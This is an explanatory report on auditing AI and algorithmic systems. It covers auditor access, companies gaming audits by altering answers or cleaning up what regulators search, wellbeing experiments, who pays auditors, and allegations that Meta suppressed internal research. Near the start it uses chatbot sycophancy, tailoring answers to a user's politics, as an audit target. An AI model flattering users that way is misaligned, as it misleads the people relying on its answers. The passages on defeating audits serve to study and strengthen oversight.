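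Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than sending a system queries and reading its answers. When their paper appeared, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had mostly relied on queries alone. A system accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which to try, and they miss rare failures. They also cannot examine the system's parts separately, so when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may not be able to tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because its explanation often does not match how it reached its answer.

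The paper illustrates the difference with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, but finding no difference is weak evidence about questions the auditor didn't ask. An auditor who can also see the model's internal activity can test whether another program can work out the user's politics from it. If that program fails, the chatbot is less likely to be adapting to the user's politics on any question. The paper acknowledges that methods for reading a model's internal activity are imperfect.

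Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors could run tests remotely without being able to copy the weights, or work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements. They note that international inspectors already work inside nuclear facilities.

Cen and Alur put more weight on queries. They argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access, because the same training data or design can produce many different models, and only the finished model shows how it behaves. They give the example of Facebook's News Feed, which in about 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. An auditor who read that formula might have questioned it, but it took an analysis of actual posts to show that those attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately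 likely to contain misinformation.

Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions and are not always enough, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Their main objection to full access is that audits that depend on the details of one system are harder to standardise and repeat.

Partial access can also leave important questions open. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which was based on only part of the platform's code, lists the points where the analysis could go no further because the missing information lay with engineers or in settings that X had not disclosed. Reading code can answer narrow questions. In an Australian court case, experts reviewed the hotel site Trivago's ranking algorithm and found that it favoured hotels that paid higher commissions. But harm to users usually emerges when a system is in operation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute thinks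 an inspector is unlikely to find a line of code responsible for it.

Outside-the-box access is probably the most valuable of the four for measuring effects on people, because a company's usage data and internal experiments might include evidence of how users felt a month after using the model, which the model's weights do not.

### When the auditee shows the auditor something else

Most of these methods assume that the auditor sees the same system and data as everyone else. Cen and Alur argue that this is an advantage of auditing AI, because a recruiter can pretend to have fair preferences during an audit, while an AI system's answers will match its behaviour in practice. That is true only if the auditee gives the auditor access to the system that the public uses and does not alter its answers.

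Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on its platforms. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for when looking for scam advertisements. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators would have seen fewer scams without Meta having to check all its advertisers.

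A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and a lender's true gap is 11 points. The regulator submits 200 cases from each group. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so the lender can pass by changing two answers. In general, the number of changes needed is at least (d − e) × n, where d is the true gap, e is the permitted gap and n is the size of the smaller group.

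The regulator could include some cases whose real answers it already knows, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If 20 of the 400 cases were known to the regulator and the lender could not recognise them, the regulator would have about a 10% chance of catching a lender that changed two answers (1 − (1 − 2/400)^20).

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit questions in a much longer list of cases that the company must answer. The auditor then reads some of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that conceals which ones were read. Because a dishonest company can't target the answers that count, it has to falsify many more, which makes it easier to catch.

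Other researchers have proposed that auditors use private knowledge of the correct answers, or that companies supply cryptographic proofs of fairness that keep the model secret. Such proofs can require a lot of computing power. The audit could also run on secure hardware, but then everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

These defences mainly protect tests of a system's answers. They would not stop a company from choosing which employees an auditor meets, or from leaving an unfavourable internal study out of the files it hands over. Hidden questions also require a regulator that can make the company take part.

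### Randomised experiments: leaving Facebook and Instagram

A randomised experiment is the most direct way to find out whether a product changes how people feel. Researchers recruit participants, measure their mood, randomly assign some of them to use the product, and later measure everyone's mood again. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the groups' moods then differ by more than chance would explain, the product is the likely cause.

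In a deactivation experiment, some existing users stop using a product while others continue. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such study of emotional state up to that time. The study took place before the 2020 US presidential election and also produced the voting result discussed earlier.

Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of users' feeds. Participants had to use the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to give it up for $25 a week. The main samples contained 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly selected 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off it for the first week only, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away. Because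 everyone deactivated for at least a week, knowing they were in a deactivation study was less likely to make the two groups answer differently.

Before and after, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. They chose from five answers ranging from "never" to "all of the time", and the researchers combined the three responses into an index.

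Some people in the deactivation group went back to the platform early. On a given day in the final five weeks, 15–20% of them used it, compared with about 90% of the control group. To estimate the effect of staying away completely, the researchers divided the difference in mood between the groups by the difference in use. On Facebook, the offer of $150 reduced days of use by about 87%, so a raw difference of roughly 0.052 SD became 0.052 ÷ 0.87, or 0.060 SD.

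Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. Only the Facebook result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes in the wider study. The Instagram result had a p-value of 0.016 before the correction, but the corrected figure was 0.14, above the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Both effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the middle of the population to just above the 52nd percentile. The average across the two platforms and three feelings is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 419 trials, which found that psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD.

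Between a quarter and a third of participants also provided usable records of their phone use. Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but total time on apps fell by only nine minutes. People who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps. The experiment therefore compared these platforms mostly with other apps and only slightly with offline activities. An earlier experiment that relied on participants' own estimates found a larger shift to offline activities, which shows the value of combining a survey with logs.

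The study has several limits:

- **Self-report:** Three questions about feelings cannot cover all of wellbeing, and participants knew that they were in an experiment.
- **Short period:** The deactivation group had only five extra weeks away, and the weeks before an election are unusual.
- **Volunteers:** Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part. They were more liberal and more politically active than other users. The researchers weighted the results to correct for such differences, but could not do so for traits they had not measured.
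- **Network effects:** The effect could be quite different if participants' friends had left with them.

These limits could bias the result in different directions. The short break probably leads to an underestimate of slow harms, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue of such experiments. But people who will leave a platform for $25 a week may be those who gain least from it, so the result could overstate the harm to other users.

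Meta drew the sample and deactivated the accounts, and several of its employees were co-authors. The academics were unpaid and had the final say on the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication. A company can still affect an experiment on its product even when it doesn't control the analysis. Godinot and colleagues note that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of the platform and polarisation.

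### Why audits rarely measure wellbeing

Measuring wellbeing takes time. An auditor can test a CV-ranking program in an afternoon, but the deactivation experiment needed six weeks and two rounds of surveys. An audit of a platform's controls usually describes them at one moment. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to manage risks to users' wellbeing, among other risks, but the auditors' task is to judge how well the platform manages them, which they can do without measuring anybody's wellbeing.

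Detecting small effects also requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD) at the usual 5% threshold, a simple trial needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group. That is about 220 people per group for an effect of 0.27 SD, the average for psychological treatments, and about 4,400 for 0.060 SD. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers reduces these numbers somewhat. An effect of 0.060 SD may still matter when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

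An average can hide harm because people react differently. If a product lowered wellbeing by 0.5 SD for one user in ten and raised it by 0.05 SD for everyone else, the average effect would be almost zero. The largest improvement from leaving Instagram was 0.111 SD, among women aged 18–24. The estimates for all other groups were less than half as large. Allcott and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they had not planned the comparison in advance, and the evidence that the groups differed was fairly weak (p = 0.062).

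The experiment needed a comparison group because the control groups' mood fell by 0.07–0.09 SD as the election approached. Leaving Facebook offset only part of this fall, so an auditor who had followed only the people who left would have seen them become slightly less happy and might have blamed the break. Comparing heavy users with light users would also have been unreliable. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the errors went in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign.

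Outsiders can run deactivation experiments, but usually on a smaller scale. Two of the researchers on the 2020 study had previously recruited Facebook users through advertisements and randomised 2,897 people, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.060 SD. For the 2020 study, Meta invited 10.6 million users and used its own records to check who had stayed off Facebook. An auditor would need the company's help to do the same.

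## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Auditors report more accurately when the organisation they examine does not choose or pay them, at least if somebody also checks their work. The best evidence comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which researchers and the pollution regulator of the state of Gujarat changed the terms on which auditors worked.

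### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the regulator. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and wrote a report. The plant chose the auditor, negotiated the price and paid. These were second-party audits by the definitions given earlier, though Duflo and colleagues call them third-party audits.

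As safeguards, the rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the low prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000.

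The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly placed the other 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
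4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Towards the end, the same colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. One of the pollutants was particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the re-checks found 59% of plants above it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously close together. The table gives the share of particulate readings that were between 75% and 100% of the limit.

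| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors were apparently inventing figures just under the legal limit so that plants would look compliant without standing out. If the plants' true emissions had clustered there, for example because plants cleaned their smoke only as much as the law required, the re-checks would have clustered there too, and they did not.

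Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of all readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimated reduction, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest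 readings.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditor, because the researchers introduced that change together with others. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the rest. If a regulator assigns auditors but pays them too little, they still can't afford to do the tests. If auditors earn more but nobody re-checks their work, they can keep the money without doing the tests, or take a bribe as well. And if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts customers. Some evidence suggests that the bonus had its own effect, because reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 SD, relative to the trend, when the bonus began. That comparison is not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

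### What carries over to AI

An AI company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a textile plant that does, because either can decline to hire that auditor again. However, Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy in AI audits.

The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney, measure the same pollutant with the same technology and compare the result with a legal limit. A few AI audits also produce a number that someone else could check. For example, a second auditor with the same records could recalculate the impact ratio that New York City requires for hiring tools.

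Wellbeing has no such agreed quantity and no legal limit. Two honest auditors of a companion chatbot could reach opposite conclusions by choosing different measures. A regulator that paid a bonus for matching the re-check would reward auditors for guessing which questionnaire the checker would use. The developer may also have changed the chatbot between the audit and the re-check.

A regulator could assign AI auditors and pay them from a central fund without settling on a measure. The Gujarat results do not show whether that would be enough, because every plant under the new system also faced re-checks. Accurate reports would not necessarily change the product, either. The Gujarat plants had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment.

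### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In 2019 a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, alleging that HireVue used unfair and deceptive practices, which the company denies. In 2020 HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. The software scored applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked them. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

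ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a researcher on AI fairness, and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical applicants about how the software might fail and what that would mean for them. It also reviewed the company's documents. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, ORCAA's report contains no analysis of code or training data. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

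The audit left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds for particular employers. ORCAA checked whether the scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but not whether high scorers later did the job well. HireVue hired another firm, Landers Workforce Science, to assess validity. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on its progress in fixing problems.

The audit did usefully find that the software referred videos from different ethnic groups to human scorers at different rates. It referred about 5% of videos overall, because they contained too little speech. HireVue found that minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". It began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals. Equal referral rates do not show that the new scores were fair, but the company might not have looked into the gap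 without the audit. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, called the audit an example that other businesses should follow. ORCAA deserves less credit for the change in Kahn's headline, because HireVue had begun to phase out facial analysis before the audit.

HireVue controlled public access to the report. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) sent readers to HireVue for a copy, and they had to accept a legal agreement before reading it. HireVue's press release called the audited assessment "a representative use case", and the company's announcement, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), also called it representative. ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". These descriptions could all be true, since an assessment can be typical of HireVue's ready-made products without being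 typical of its business. But someone who read only the press release would probably have thought that ORCAA examined more than it did.

HireVue denies that it misrepresented the audit. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*) that the company was open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. Zuloaga said the two firms chose one that overlapped substantially with the assessments most applicants take. HireVue also pointed out that it had published the report and had stated in the press release that the audit covered a specific scenario. Zuloaga later told HR Brew (*What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022) that ORCAA had received every analysis it asked for.

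ORCAA's report says it encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case because hard cases are more informative. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that any complaints about how the results came out had to do with the lack of legal standards for audits. Whatever O'Neil's reason for not commenting, ORCAA was not publicly correcting HireVue's description of the work.

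### pymetrics and Northeastern University

The startup pymetrics asked job applicants to play twelve online games and used models to compare their play with that of an employer's best staff. It promised that its models satisfied the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. In 2020 it paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to check this promise. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes unusually careful terms for the audit.

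Pymetrics paid the university through a research grant instead of paying the auditors directly. All the money arrived before the team delivered its findings, so the company could not withhold it over a bad result. The auditors had considered working unpaid, but thought this would set a precedent that excluded auditors without another income and exploited graduate students.

The auditors kept the right to publish their results whatever they found, but not the company's code, data or internal manuals. They agreed to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it in public. They did not tell the company which tests they would run. Their web page, *Algorithm Audits*, includes the contract, the budget and an agreement in which Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, promised not to work for a competitor.

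In return, the team saw the source code, internal documents and records of seven client projects, one of them with its full data. The auditors tried to make the system approve an unfair model by feeding it deliberately biased data, and failed. They concluded that the software did what pymetrics said it did. They had to trust the company to some extent, because pymetrics drew the sample of projects and supplied the computer they worked on. At the end they watched an employee build a model, to confirm that the process they had examined was the one actually in use.

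The question, however, was narrow. Before starting, the team agreed not to challenge the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or its choice of groups, and not to test combinations of race and sex. To see why combinations matter, suppose that 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job and pass at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60% | 40% | 50% |
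| White applicants | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Both | 55% | 50% | |

The impact ratio is 50 ÷ 55, or 0.91, for both women and Black applicants, so the model meets the four-fifths rule for each group. Yet Black women pass at only two-thirds of the rate of Black men or white women (40 ÷ 60 = 0.67). An auditor who kept to the agreed question would have had to approve this model. The pymetrics auditors explained that US regulators had proposed the four-fifths rule and did not treat combinations of race and gender as protected categories.

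The team also did not ask whether the games could identify good employees. Wilson told HR Brew that a computer scientist was not fully qualified to judge that, and the company's chief executive said a separate validation study was under review. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue that audits are commonly limited in this way, with the developer setting the scope in advance, usually as bias between legally protected groups.

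Four pymetrics employees co-authored the peer-reviewed article reporting that their company had passed the audit (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*). A note in the article says that they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors alone wrote the original audit report.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* notes that the more thorough audit came from academics with other sources of income, and the less thorough one from a firm that depended on its clients. This is consistent with the idea that an auditor's source of income affects how thorough the audit is, but two audits are too few to establish it, especially when the auditors used such different methods. Both companies also volunteered to be audited. A company that expected to fail would have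 had little reason to volunteer, so a pass in a voluntary audit is little evidence about companies that never asked for one.

### Meeting a standard and missing its purpose

Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditing organisation ForHumanity, told HR Brew that reports like these were not audits but "a consulting gig", partly because the auditors had no independent standard to follow. Forensic laboratories do have such a standard, but it has not solved the problem. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, April 2026) examined audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which US laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples from crime scenes.

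An analyst estimates how many people's DNA is in the sample and enters that number into the software. The software then calculates how well the DNA fits two rival explanations, such as that it came from the suspect and two strangers, or from three strangers. Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory must test it to find out which kinds of sample it handles reliably. Two federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested.

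In 2020, a standards board published rules for such tests, called ASB 018. Jin and colleagues compared the rules with five public reports from four laboratories, all on a program called STRmix. They found that all five reports could count as compliant if each requirement was read as permissively as possible. Three of the reports were older than the standard, so the laboratories that produced them could have met it without changing anything.

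The reports nevertheless missed much of what the standard was for:

- Two laboratories gave the software the true number of people in each sample, which an analyst in a real case does not know. When New York City's laboratory used its analysts' estimates, they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several wrong results followed.
- Maryland's laboratory found that the software missed true contributors in up to 16% of tests. It described this performance as "expected", but its report had not said beforehand what error rate would be too high.
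- None of the laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any type of DNA sample. One New York report said that false matches were "not a failure of STRmix".

Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard. The standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, but not to measure how wrong estimates affect accuracy. Its drafters wanted tests to reveal the software's "limitations", but they did not define the word or tell laboratories to list any limitations.

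The standard also doesn't specify who must do the audit, so developers may do it themselves. According to a memo at the start of Colorado's report, ESR, a developer of the software, supplied the summary and data for the audit. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that developers carried out some of the audits in whole or in part.

The study is small. The researchers found only five reports in a voluntary repository, although at least 91 US laboratories use STRmix. An accreditation body might also read the requirements more strictly than they did. Two of the authors frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software, so they have expertise but perhaps also a stake in the argument. Still, anyone can check the wording of the requirements, and one federal judge counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

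Having someone else pay the auditor would not have closed these gaps, because an auditor chosen and paid by a court could "consider" a problem just as briefly. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, had a fixed limit to report against, so once they had a reason to be honest, they knew what to report.

### Access and reputation

Defenders of paid audits reply that a company will show a contractor things it would never show an outsider. The pymetrics audit supports this. An outsider could have played the games and perhaps seen a result, but could not have read the source code or tried to defeat the company's fairness tests.

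Auditors can get access to a company that did not choose or pay them. In Gujarat, assigned auditors entered plants that had not selected them, because the law required an audit. Payment by the company helps most with access where no such law exists, but there the company can also refuse an audit. O'Neil told The Markup that ORCAA most often lost a job because a lawyer feared the audit. If ORCAA found a problem that the company could not fix, the company would lose "plausible deniability". Auditors also may not use all the access they are offered. By HireVue's account, ORCAA could have had whatever it wanted, but it concentrated on how the software affected people and did not examine the code.

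The other common defence is that an auditor who approves bad products should eventually lose the public's trust, and with it the business. Some auditors do turn down work to protect their reputations. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when clients demanded to review the results before publication. But such clients can look for a more obliging auditor.

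In finance, a bankruptcy can expose a bad audit. Ernst & Young's reputation suffered after its client Wirecard turned out to be missing $2 billion. Brookings argues that no comparable event exposes a bad algorithm audit. A company does not go bankrupt because its hiring software discriminates, and a rejected applicant rarely has the data to prove it. Auditors also have no established legal liability if a court later finds discrimination in a system they cleared.

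Concern for reputation can even make audits less accurate if auditors need the good opinion of the companies they audit. Auditors in Gujarat had an incentive to build a reputation for leniency among the plants. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding about two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

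Reputation can reward strict AI auditors only if the people who rely on audits know which auditors are strict. The Markup reports that nondisclosure agreements cover almost all audit reports, so an employer choosing between two hiring tools usually can't tell how strict each tool's auditor was.

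## What happened to Meta's research on its users' wellbeing?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has several times found signs that its products harmed some users. Outsiders learned of many of those findings only through leaks and lawsuits. Former employees and plaintiffs accuse the company of stopping studies, dropping questions and cutting data from presentations. Meta denies suppressing research.

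These products are AI systems, because machine learning ranks the posts and videos that each person sees. Thomas Wynter, a senior researcher at Meta, told a colleague in 2023 that the ranking algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement", for teenagers as much as for anyone else. The legal news service MLex (2026) reported that a Tennessee jury saw that message in August 2026. Few other AI developers have had to disclose as much as Meta about how they studied their products' effects.

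The evidence varies in strength. Internal documents record what employees wrote at the time, but lawyers on one side usually chose the excerpts. Plaintiffs' filings contain allegations that no court has yet tested. Witnesses testify under oath, but they may be mistaken, loyal or resentful. Meta's answers come from its spokespeople, executives and lawyers, who have an interest in the outcome.

### The 2021 leak

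In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published as the "Facebook Files". One slide from 2019 read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress that the research he had seen suggested that connecting with people through social apps could benefit mental health. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, compares his statement with the slide.

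Both could be true, since an app might help a girl who uses it to talk to friends and harm one who uses it to compare her body with other people's. But while Zuckerberg told Congress about the benefit, Congress learned about the harm from a leak. Meta's researchers seem to have asked a reasonable question and found an unwelcome answer, so the fault lay in what Meta released.

The slide's "one in three" refers to girls who already had body-image issues, not to all girls, but the wording is easy to misread. If 40% of girls had such issues, for example, a third of them would be about 13% of all girls. The loose wording came from Meta's own staff, who wrote the slide.

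### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen on a project, code-named Mercury, to find out what happened when people deactivated Facebook. The project became public in November 2025 through a court filing on behalf of US school districts that are suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. According to an internal document from the filing, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who left Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison".

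The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher allegedly objected that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that staying silent would be like tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. According to KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*, staff assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. The districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

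Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. That is possible. Participants knew they had left Facebook, and those who had read that it was bad for them may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly. The break also lasted only a week. The two news reports give no sample size or effect size, do not mention a control group, and differ on whether participants gave up Facebook alone or Instagram as well. When the filing appeared, the documents it quoted were not public, and Meta was opposing the request to unseal them, though Stone said the company objected only to the breadth of the request.

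Still, Stone's explanation is incomplete. The press was criticising Facebook well before 2020, so a team that thought bad publicity would spoil the answers could have said so before seeing them. If Meta raised the objection only afterwards, it matters whether it would have rejected a favourable result from the same method. Meta could also have improved the design, for example by having the comparison group leave for a week too, as in the published deactivation experiment of 2020.

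That experiment found a small benefit from leaving Facebook, which supports the direction of Mercury's result but not necessarily its size. Meta also deserves credit for taking part without the power to block publication. If the districts are right about Mercury, Meta distorted that evaluation first in the analysis, by discounting a result it disliked, and then by withholding the result.

In 2022 Wynter mentioned in another chat that "deprivation studies show wellbeing gains" when people stop using Facebook. Outside researchers had also studied this question, so he may not have meant Mercury.

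### Asking users about bad experiences

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to work on safety. He is closely associated with the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), an Instagram survey that asked people about their own bad experiences. According to Tech Oversight, the survey covered bullying, unwanted advances, and content that promoted self-harm or made people compare themselves unfavourably with others.

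A survey like this can give a very different picture from a count of harmful posts. Suppose a teenager sees 300 posts a day, and one in every 2,000 contains bullying. A company could accurately report that bullying made up 0.05% of what people saw. But if the bullying posts are spread at random, the teenager has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one in a week of 2,100 posts (1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^2,100). A survey can also pick up distress from posts that break no rule, such as a flattering holiday photo. But no survey can show by itself that Instagram made anyone's mental health worse.

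Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company wanted to increase the number of teenagers' sessions rather than their total time in the app, though he admitted that total time had also been rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. Compared with a time target, a session target gives a team less reason to prolong each visit and more reason to bring teenagers back more often. Neither sessions nor total time measures wellbeing. Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies* reports that a former Facebook safety executive told the same jury that Meta's definition of "problematic use" was deficient and lacked data.

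Béjar told a federal jury that pay and performance reviews for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used the products and for how long. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said, according to ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026). Meta's lawyers replied that Béjar had averaged only three hours a week as a consultant and knew little about the company's safety work after 2015, California Insider reports. This is a fair challenge to his account of Meta's priorities, but a weaker one to the survey, because the answers came from users.

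Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, claims that internal messages show Meta had a policy of deleting BEEF research, and cites testimony by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. The group's one-line summary is weak evidence for such a serious charge. At a trial in New Mexico, Bryce Bartlett, Meta's vice president for analytics and research, rejected earlier testimony that leaked research revealed a high prevalence of bullying and other harmful content. But on cross-examination he had to address documents in which a substantial share of teenagers felt they had little or no control over their use of Instagram (Swift (2026), in *Meta VP disputes link between social media, teen mental health*).

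### Lawyers and the virtual-reality studies

The fullest account of lawyers shaping Meta's research comes from Jason Sattizahn, a neuroscientist who worked there from 2018 to 2024. In 2025 he and five other current and former researchers gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes how Meta tightened its control of research after the 2021 leak by requiring researchers on sensitive subjects to clear their plans, data and reports with an assigned lawyer. Sattizahn says the company stopped some studies, softened the findings of others, and had outside contractors store reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

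In 2022 Sattizahn began to study people who used Meta's virtual-reality headsets. In his early research, 44% of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness (39%) to physical sexual advances (14%). The harm caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn says Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. A survey without those questions could still count incidents, but researchers could learn much less from it about how the incidents affected people. He also says Meta told him to describe the harm as an industry-wide problem, although his data showed that it was specific to Meta.

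The most serious allegation concerns Germany, where Sattizahn says his team learned that underage children using the headsets had faced demands for sex acts and nude photographs. He says Meta ordered the team to erase the evidence. Dani Lever, a Meta spokeswoman, replied that privacy rules require companies to delete information from children under 13 if they collected it without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn (2025) answers in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that the researchers did not interview the child or collect identifying details, and that the child's mother had consented to discuss what happened. The interview record might have settled the dispute, but he says it no longer exists.

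Meta also said that its lawyers never edit results and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and wellbeing in virtual reality since 2022. Lever called the disclosures "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Sattizahn says that lawyers edited the results in nearly all the reports he published after the leak, and that he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of those studies. The number of studies is a weak defence, because a company could run 180 surveys without asking about distress.

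Sattizahn is hostile to Meta and wants Congress to act against it. His statement attributes bad motives to the company throughout. But other people have made similar claims under oath. In August 2026 a former researcher told the Tennessee jury that Meta had unethically suppressed and interfered with internal research (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*). That witness may belong to the same group of six, so the two accounts may not be independent.

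### Courts disagree about the lawyers' advice

Attorney–client privilege normally lets a company keep its lawyers' advice secret, but it does not protect advice sought to commit a crime or fraud. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court applied this exception in the District's lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers' mental health. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes her finding that Meta's lawyers had "explicitly advised Meta researchers" to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, specifically to limit the company's potential liability.

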